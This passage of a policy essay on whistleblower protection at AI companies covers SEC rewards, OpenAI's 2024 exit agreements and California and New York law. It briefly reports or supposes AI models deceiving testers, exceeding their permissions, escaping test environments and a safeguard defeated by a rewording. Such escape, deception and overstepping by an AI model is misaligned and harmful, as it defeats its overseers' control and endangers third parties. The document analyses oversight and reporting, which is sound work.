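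Other events could have produced some of that pattern. New sentencing guidelines in 1991 substantially raised corporate fines, which had averaged only $320,000 in 1990 and 1991. Heavier fines deter cartels directly and also make immunity more valuable. The percentages also depend on Miller's model of how cartels form and collapse, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. By contrast, Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme had made collusion more difficult.

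It is also unclear how much prosecutors learn from leniency applications that they didn't already know. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimated that 80 to 90% of American applications arrived after the department had opened an investigation. Those applicants could still provide documents and witnesses, but most did not provide the first warning. Late evidence is still valuable in a price-fixing case, but when an AI system is out of control, the warning matters most.

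By 2019 specialists were debating a perceived decline in leniency applications (Competition Policy International, 2019). One possible reason is that a confession protects a company from prosecutors but not from its customers, who can sue for damages. Congress had tried to reduce this problem in 2004 by letting successful applicants who cooperate with those customers pay only for the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount.

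### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Companies confess to taking part in cartels, but somebody else exposes most corporate frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to the person or body that first brought each one to light.

The people whose job was to catch fraud did rather badly. According to the 2007 version of the paper, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, revealed 6% of the cases and auditors revealed 14%. Employees revealed 19%, regulators of particular industries 16% and the media 14%. After Congress tightened corporate accounting rules in 2002, people and bodies with an explicit mandate to find fraud did better, but they still uncovered only slightly more than half of the cases.

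Dyck and colleagues report that in 82% of cases where the whistleblower was publicly named, the employee claimed that the company had fired them, driven them to resign or significantly changed their duties. These accounts come from large, well-known scandals, and people who stayed anonymous may have done better. Still, the figure is high enough that a sensible employee who looked at earlier cases would expect to suffer for reporting.

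Dyck and colleagues tested whether money makes a difference by comparing health care with other industries. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The government buys a great deal of health care, so employees in that industry are much more likely to be eligible for a reward. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues also looked for an increase in frivolous lawsuits due to the rewards and found none.

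The comparison is informative, but it is not an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in ways that could also matter, such as the number of professionals who have ethical duties to patients. The study, like the research on cartels, covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. If employees in some industries rarely report fraud, their companies' frauds may be missing from the sample.

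Whistleblowers who received rewards give a different account of why they acted. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. All of them said that the money had not motivated them to take part. Of the 22 who had worked inside the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. People have an obvious reason to deny acting for money, and the sample contains only people whose cases succeeded. But both findings could be true, because a reward may persuade someone who already wants to speak that she can afford to.

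### What the SEC gets for its rewards

Congress created the best-known American whistleblower reward programme in 2010, and the SEC runs it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The figures below come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Paid to whistleblowers | SEC enforcement actions |
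|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The rising number of tips is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because two people sent a large share of them. They sent nearly 7,000 in 2023 and over 14,000 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, and about 12,000 in 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without them, the SEC received roughly 11,400 tips in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. Tips from everyone else therefore fell slightly in 2024, when the total surged, and rose much more than the total did in 2025.

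Payments also fluctuate because a single large case can dominate a year and awards usually come long after the tips that earned them. In 2026 the SEC made 65 awards, up from 48 the year before. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, nevertheless thinks the agency has become less generous but still supports the programme. Her law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger awards. The 56% fall in enforcement actions since 2023 is more worrying for future whistleblowers, because the SEC can only pay them a share of the penalties it imposes.

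According to the 2025 report, the SEC refused awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. This rate doesn't measure how many tips were useful, because most people who send a tip never claim an award, and some claimants contributed nothing to the case. The SEC barred five claimants from the programme that year for frivolous claims.

One whistleblower received about $2 million for information that led the SEC to open an investigation into an ongoing fraud. A group that shared about $12 million met investigators many times and helped them widen the case. The SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

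False Claims Act lawsuits provide better evidence on the quality of reports, because the government decides whether to join each one. Where stronger financial incentives led whistleblowers to file more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them and a larger share settled. If the money had mainly attracted opportunists, both shares should have fallen.

Sorting the tips may become harder. Two determined people could already produce nearly half of the SEC's tips, and *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers say artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips. The lawyers still expect some of these to become "compelling" cases.

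### Hospitals that record more errors

A study in medicine shows why all these counts need to be used with care. Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected well-run hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. Investigators had spent six months collecting data on drug errors from patients' charts and from staff, and Edmondson surveyed the nurses about their managers and colleagues.

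The units with better managers and working relationships had more recorded errors. Edmondson attributed this to nurses in those units talking about their mistakes, while nurses in the others hid them. A second researcher, who visited the units without knowing their error rates or survey results, found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units generally had more recorded errors.

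The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them, so it can't prove that the open units were as safe as the others. It does show that when units are ranked by recorded errors, one whose staff are afraid to report errors can rank ahead of one whose staff report them honestly.

Ordinary hospital reporting systems can miss most injuries. Cullen and colleagues (1995) reviewed charts and questioned staff to find injuries caused by drugs, then checked whether anyone had filed an incident report. They found 54 injuries, of which staff had reported three. If a new policy had persuaded staff to report 30, the hospital's official count would have risen tenfold even though no more patients had been harmed.

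A regulator that compares AI companies by the number of incidents they report could make the same mistake. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year and reports 16, while another has 40 and reports eight. The second looks twice as safe even though it had twice as many incidents. If the regulator publishes that ranking or bases inspections on it, the first company will learn to report less. To avoid this, the regulator needs a separate measure of incidents, such as a random sample of each company's logs, just as the hospital researchers needed the charts.

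### How much of this applies to AI

All of this evidence supports protecting reports, but these industries differ from frontier AI in ways that make some of the lessons apply less strongly to it and others more strongly.

Thousands of pilots make the same kinds of mistake on the same kinds of aircraft, so NASA can remove identifying details from a report and still learn from the pattern. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a dangerous failure may be the first of its kind. A regulator that hears about a model deceiving its testers will want to know which model, what test and what the logs contain. Those details make the report useful, but if the team is small, the company can also use them to work out who wrote it.

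Confidentiality for AI employees therefore has to work more like the Danish law, under which the authority keeps the report itself secret and anyone who reveals the source commits an offence. Even then, an employer can sometimes identify the source from the regulator's questions. AI employees therefore need to rely more on legal protection against retaliation than aviation workers do, since aviation employers often can't tell who reported. The Danish experience also suggests that one well-publicised leak from an AI regulator could undo years of trust. The effect would probably be stronger in AI because so many people in the industry know each other.

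Aviation's methods suit some AI problems better than others. Incidents such as AI agents exceeding their permissions, or test environments turning out to have an open internet connection, could happen often enough at several companies to form a pattern. An independent body could collect reports of these incidents, remove the companies' names and circulate the lessons. A waiver like the FAA's would also make sense for an engineer who set up a test wrongly and reported it within days. It would be less suitable if a company deliberately launched a model despite bad test results, because the FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations.

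Whoever receives the reports also has to understand them. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft when it received United's warning, and still didn't know what to do with it. NASA's analysts are mostly former pilots and controllers, who can recognise a serious problem from a short description. An AI authority would need people with comparable experience in AI, and would be competing for them with companies that pay far more. Without them, it could collect thousands of reports and miss the most serious ones.

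The evidence from cartels applies least well to AI. Leniency works on a cartel because several companies share the secret and each fears that another will confess. An AI company that hides a dangerous test result usually has no accomplice outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in was an exception because the victim could announce it. In other cases, a regulator can create a similar race to confess by reserving its best terms for a company that reports before any employee or outside evaluator does. The company then has to worry that anyone who knows about the incident might report it first. This also gives it a reason to tell fewer people, so the regulator would have to punish it for hiding incidents from its own safety staff.

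The fraud research transfers better, since AI employees also know things that auditors and regulators can't easily discover. The main difficulty is funding the rewards. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, just short of the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. Even if California paid the SEC's maximum share of 30%, the whistleblower would get $300,000, much less than many AI researchers would lose in shares alone. A reward programme for AI would have to draw on a separate fund and base payments on the value of the warning, whether or not the company had broken a law or paid a fine.

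## What companies may keep secret and what they may not forbid

Rewards and legal protection encourage people to report what they know, but companies have good reasons to make their staff keep some of it secret. A contract broad enough to cover every legitimate secret usually also covers information about dangers.

### Secrets worth keeping

The secret that most needs protecting is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model where the company can't monitor them or cut them off, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A copy is also easy to carry, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A whistleblower hardly ever needs to hand over weights, because a regulator can test the model on the company's own machines.

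An unpatched security flaw is a weakness in software that its maker hasn't fixed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI's model exploited one to escape its test environment before the Hugging Face break-in. Publishing such a flaw lets criminals attack everyone who runs the software, but the need for secrecy mostly ends once users have installed the fix. Security researchers customarily tell the maker first and publish later, often after about 90 days.

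Details that would help someone build a weapon can stay dangerous for decades. If a model has explained how to make a virus spread more easily, the explanation is just as useful to a terrorist after the company has fixed the model. The prompt that produced the answer is risky too, since a prompt that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's.

Personal data needs protection for the sake of the people it describes. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, but a conversation in which a model gave someone dangerous medical advice may be the best evidence that the model is unsafe. Someone reporting the problem can usually remove the names without weakening the evidence.

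Commercial plans, such as launch dates and prices, are different because disclosing them mainly hurts the company and its investors. Training methods fall in between, because a less cautious developer could use them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic reserves the right to redact details of its training methods and the organisations it works with from the risk reports it publishes.

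A company can protect all of this without hiding that a danger exists, how serious it is, or whether anyone has dealt with it.

### How contracts reach further

The confidentiality terms that employees accept when they join a company often cover everything that isn't public. Under such terms, an engineer breaks her contract if she tells a friend that a model failed a safety test, just as she would if she handed over the model's weights. The Right to Warn letter objects that broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring those concerns.

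A *non-disparagement agreement*, in which a person promises not to criticise a company, can forbid remarks that reveal no secrets. For example, a former engineer who signed one would break it by calling the company's published safety report inadequate.

A company can use equity to threaten people who might criticise it. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares or similar units, which *vest*, or become the employee's own, after a set period. If the company is private, employees usually can't sell them until it organises a sale, known as a tender offer. A company that can cancel vested shares, or exclude someone from tender offers, can make criticism cost that person millions of dollars.

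Even without a threat, people who own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial stake in the industry because he held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

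Forced arbitration requires employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employees can still report a danger, but if the company then punishes them for it, their colleagues and the public may never hear the evidence. An arbitrator can also enforce a promise of silence. In March 2025, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, from promoting her critical memoir. The order was based on a non-disparagement term in her severance agreement. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal AI whistleblower bills would bar companies from making employees agree to arbitration before a dispute arises.

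The most restrictive term is one that keeps the agreement itself secret. If former employees may not mention that they have promised to keep quiet, nobody can tell a person who has no complaints from one who isn't allowed to make them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used nearly all of these terms on people who left. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported on 17 May that the company's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement's secrecy term required people to keep its contents "completely confidential" and to do so "now and forever", according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong.

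Five days later, Vox published a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under OpenAI's rules, departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims, or they would lose their equity. In two cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave the employees only seven days to sign. It resisted when people asked for another week or two to find a lawyer, and a representative told one of them, "We're just doing things by the book."

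Most people signed. One former employee refused and sought legal advice, and OpenAI then told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but might have had no way to sell it. The documents behind these threats set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. They also allowed the company to cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

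Companies often pay departing staff to accept terms like these, and an employee who declines is no worse off than before. OpenAI, however, asked former staff to sign in return for equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people), and he wanted to be free to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so his refusal put none of the company's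 technical secrets at risk.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, which was weeks before the public learned of it. Vox found Altman's signature on the holding company's documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Kwon's on a letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. The signatures don't prove that either man read every clause, but both were responsible for what they signed.

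On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. The company also released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported both commitments. OpenAI also removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

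The release didn't immediately free everyone to talk. One former employee wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he still felt bound not to mention that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers than about cancellation. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't "expect that to change".

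Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity may well be true, but a company rarely has to carry out a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign. The public learned of the threat only because Kokotajlo risked his equity and others leaked documents they had reason to think they must keep secret.

### Reports that no contract can forbid

In July 2024 the dispute reached the SEC. OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, as The Washington Post (2024) reported. They made four main allegations:

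- the ban on criticism had no exception for telling the SEC about breaches of securities law;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to prevent such communication breaks the rule. It applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as to listed ones.

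A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one whom the promise had stopped from reporting. An AI company's agreement that bans all disclosure can therefore be illegal even if the employee who signed it knows nothing about securities fraud, because the ban includes disclosure to the SEC.

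This makes the rule useful against very broad contracts, but companies can comply quite easily by adding an exception for reports to the SEC. They can still forbid former employees to speak to journalists or outside evaluators. The fines are also small for a large AI company. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that restricted what its clients could tell the SEC. That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation that spring, which Vox put at about $80 billion.

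It is unclear from public reports whether the SEC opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the agency usually keeps such investigations private. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman how many times since 2023 employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed (Grassley, 2024). He later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, citing the chilling effect of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to his office.

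A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016, covers trade secrets. A person isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, which the public can't read. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy the agreements refer to. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they sue under the federal trade-secret statute.

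Suppose an engineer believes her company has lied to a regulator about a safety test, and explaining the lie means describing a secret training method. She can describe the method in confidence to the regulator, or to a lawyer while she works out what to do. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access, so she can't break into files she has no right to open. It also doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist or an independent evaluator, and it may not apply if she thinks the model is dangerous but has no reason to suspect anyone has broken the law.

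Because the immunity covers only trade-secret claims, the company might still sue her for breach of contract. But if a law protects her report, a contract can't take that protection away. Otherwise, any employer could avoid a whistleblower statute by adding a waiver to its employment contracts. Some laws state this rule expressly. Under the EU's whistleblower Directive, no agreement or condition of employment, including a forced-arbitration agreement, can waive the rights the Directive creates. California's SB 53 bans company rules that prevent the reports it protects. If no law protects a report, the contract usually governs.

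An unenforceable term can still keep people quiet, because they may not know it is unenforceable. Someone with seven days to sign and $2 million at stake is unlikely to challenge it in court. Companies can help by stating the exceptions plainly in the contract.

### What companies tell their staff now

In a policy dated 12 January, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This reverses the consent requirement that the whistleblowers alleged in 2024.

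The policy is much more restrictive about other recipients. OpenAI defines outside authorities as government bodies, including Congress, and treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The promise therefore does not cover talking to independent evaluators unless the company has authorised the conversation. This limit matters in the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of the researchers says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations.

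When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it would continue to prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cited national security as the reason. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. This argument has some force against a right to publish, but it is weak against a right to report to officials in confidence, because Congress already allows people who suspect a violation of the law to give trade secrets to officials.

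Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June that year, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

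In November 2025 Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic has since published a policy that covers reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports insiders, found it unclear how the new policy fits with the company's other rules. AIWI also wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects people who raise such concerns internally.

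Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison that seems to predate Anthropic's policy, lists all three as disclosing minimal information about whistleblowing and having no public policy. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether these companies' exit agreements have improved since 2024. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

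Publishing an internal policy is a start, but AIWI points out that such a policy doesn't normally give employees rights they can enforce in court, especially if their contracts let the company dismiss them at will. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is most valuable to an employee when a statute also protects the same report.

### What an engineer can tell different people

Suppose an engineer tests a safeguard meant to stop an unreleased model from helping people make nerve agents. She finds a rewording of the request that gets past it in 40 of 50 attempts. The company has told the public and its investors that the safeguard blocks 99% of such requests, and it plans to launch the model in two weeks.

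The things she knows vary widely in sensitivity. The wording and the model's answers could help someone kill people. The failure rate and the launch date are confidential but much less dangerous. The company's 99% claim is already public.

| Recipient | What she can tell them | What she should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | The wording, the 40 failures, the test logs and her view that the launch should wait | The full answers, except to people who need them for the repair; any real users' names |
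| An authority | The model, the failure rate, the 99% claim, the launch date, who knows, and where the company keeps the logs | The wording and answers until the authority has a secure way to receive them; weights; unrelated business plans |
| An outside evaluator working for the company | Whatever the evaluator's agreement covers, probably including the failure rate and how she ran the test | The answers, if the evaluator can reproduce the failure without them; anything outside the agreement |
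| A journalist | If other routes have failed, that internal tests contradict the company's public claim and that she has reported this | The wording, the answers, the logs, how the trick works, and colleagues' names |

She can share nearly everything with her manager, because the manager is already bound by the company's confidentiality rules and somebody has to fix the safeguard. But she shouldn't paste the nerve-agent instructions into an email to the whole team.

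The authority needs enough information to act before the launch. If it knows where the logs are, it may be able to demand them from the company, so she may not have to copy them. If she reports to the SEC that investors may have been misled, Rule 21F-17 bars the company from using its contract to stop her. The trade-secret immunity applies if she reports a suspected violation in confidence. She might be wrong, for instance because the company based its 99% figure on a later version of the safeguard, but neither rule requires her to prove her case first.

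An evaluator could confirm the failure independently, which would make it much harder for the company to dismiss. But if the evaluator has no agreement with the company, the engineer has far less protection, because the law treats telling a nonprofit differently from telling a government official, even when the nonprofit understands the problem better. She would be safer asking the company to approve the conversation, or suggesting that the authority bring in the evaluator.

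Telling the journalist is the riskiest option, both for her and for the public. Neither American rule covers the conversation. In the EU, public disclosure can be protected if she has already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. Even if the account is careful, people who learn that the safeguard has a flaw may look for it. She has little reason to take that risk if the company is repairing the flaw and has postponed the launch, but her case for going public is much stronger if the company has ignored her and the authority hasn't responded.

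A journalist shouldn't have the wording, and can't verify the 80% failure rate without it. But they can ask the company whether its own tests support the 99% claim and whether an independent evaluator may check it. A refusal would give readers a reason to doubt the company's figure, though it wouldn't prove the engineer right.

A blanket ban on disclosure would cover both the 99% claim and the nerve-agent instructions. The engineer could tell only her manager, whose bonus may depend on the launch, and the company could keep misleading its investors. A blanket right to disclose would let her post the wording online before anyone had tried to repair the safeguard. It would also protect a colleague who did the same because of a misunderstanding. An authority can discard a mistaken report with little harm done, but nobody can recall instructions for a nerve agent once thousands of people have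 copied them. It therefore makes sense to protect confidential reports to authorities even when they rest on limited evidence, and to expect someone who goes public to take more care and usually to have tried reporting the problem first.

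## Which people and which reports the law protects

Whether the law protects a report usually depends on who makes it, what it is about, how sure the reporter is, and who receives it. In AI, the subject causes the most difficulty, because few laws protect a warning of danger when nobody has broken a rule.

Suppose an engineer builds the closed environments where her company tests how well an AI agent can hack. The agent should attack only simulated targets, but she finds that a program inside one environment can reach the internet. Earlier tests suggest the agent is skilled enough to exploit this. She thinks it could escape during next week's test and break into other people's computers. She warns her manager and then a government authority, and the company fires her. The agent has not escaped, and she doesn't know of any law the company has broken.

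The table compares the main laws that might help her. All were in force at the start of December 2026 except the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a bill.

| Law | Who can report | About what | Belief required | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Violations of law | Reasonable cause to believe | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
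| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's safety rules | Reasonable cause to believe | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | A supervisor, or a public body (usually after trying to tell the employer) |
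| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and some of their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Reasonable belief | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or an internal investigator |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Any individual | Breaches of securities law | Reasonable belief | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; poor responses to a danger; security lapses | Reasonable belief | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
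| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and others | Breaches of listed kinds of EU law, including the AI Act | Reasonable grounds | The company, an authority, or in some cases the public |

The laws all require much the same degree of belief, but they differ in how many things the engineer must have reasonable grounds to believe. Under section 1102.5, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken a law. Under SB 53, she may need reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists, that it is one of a few listed kinds, and that it could kill or injure a certain number of people.

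### Broken rules in California

Section 1102.5 bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting something she reasonably believes is illegal, or for refusing to take part in it. On its own, it gives the engineer little protection, because no general law requires companies to seal their test environments. The agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, but it hasn't yet.

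SB 53 improves her position by placing legal duties on the company. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. If the framework commits the company to checking for internet access before every hacking test, and her manager skipped the check, the company has probably broken the law. She can report that under section 1102.5, whatever her job.

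Under SB 53, any employee can now report that a large developer has ignored its own framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as the Act's major success.

This protection depends on how specific the company's promises are. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls xAI's framework "barebones" and says it covers the company's practices in general terms. If a company promises only to take appropriate precautions, the engineer will struggle to show that a particular open connection breaks the promise. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, since staff could report them for breaking any specific commitment.

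An engineer may also not know whether her employer meets the thresholds. In January 2026 LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to also exceed the revenue threshold. The number may have grown since, but section 1102.5 still covers staff at smaller developers without the new rules that make it useful.

### Danger without a broken rule in California

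SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a *catastrophic risk*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

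1. giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

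Under these thresholds, 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies, but 50 deaths are not. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and worries that it will discourage reports, because nobody can calculate the exact harm that a new kind of AI failure might cause. The threshold applies to the size of the harm, not its likelihood. An employee who thinks there is a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths could therefore qualify if a court accepts that 2% is a "material" risk, a term the Act doesn't define.

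The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If an unsupervised agent stole $2 million from each of 600 businesses over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident, far below the threshold. The definition can also exclude attacks that people direct. LawAI gives the example of a cyberattack that a model carries out on a human's instructions, which doesn't count however many people it harms.

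Only a "covered employee" can use this part of the Act. That means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Act lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death, injury or damage to property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
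- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list determines whose job qualifies, and a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any incident has occurred. That answers Luskin's (2025) objection, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, that concerns shouldn't have to result in such dramatic events before an employee can report them. She has a stronger objection that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees in other jobs.

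It is unclear how many employees the law still covers under this restriction. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading might include only specialists in catastrophic risk. It sees one advantage in the restriction, since the people best placed to judge a risk will make better-informed reports. But someone outside the safety team may notice a problem first. A network technician who found the open connection might have no protection for reporting the same danger as the engineer.

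Neither California law protects contractors, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

The engineer probably counts as a covered employee, because her job is to keep agents contained. An escape fits the third kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company fits the second. It is harder for her to show that the harm would be large enough. If the agent could reach hospital networks, she might reasonably fear more than 50 serious injuries. If the likely result is stolen data at one software company, her case is weaker, even though the security failure would be the same.

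SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making, adopting or enforcing a rule or contract that prevents covered employees from making the reports the Act protects, so the company can be in breach before anyone has tried to report. The ban doesn't stop it from forbidding staff to talk to journalists or independent evaluators. "Attorney General" almost certainly means California's rather than the federal one, because another section requires the Attorney General to summarise these reports for the state's Legislature every year, though Luskin thinks the term is unclear. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and LawAI thinks one may not.

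### New York's lower threshold

New York protects more people and more kinds of reports. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to even one person.

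Someone usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious or that her supervisor would destroy evidence. The engineer has already told her manager. If she worked in New York and could explain how the agent might reach a hospital or a water plant, she would have a good claim without estimating how many people it might hurt.

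She would have more trouble if she expected the agent only to steal data or money, because that may not endanger anyone's health or safety. She would then be better off if she could show that the company was breaking the law.

### The federal patchwork

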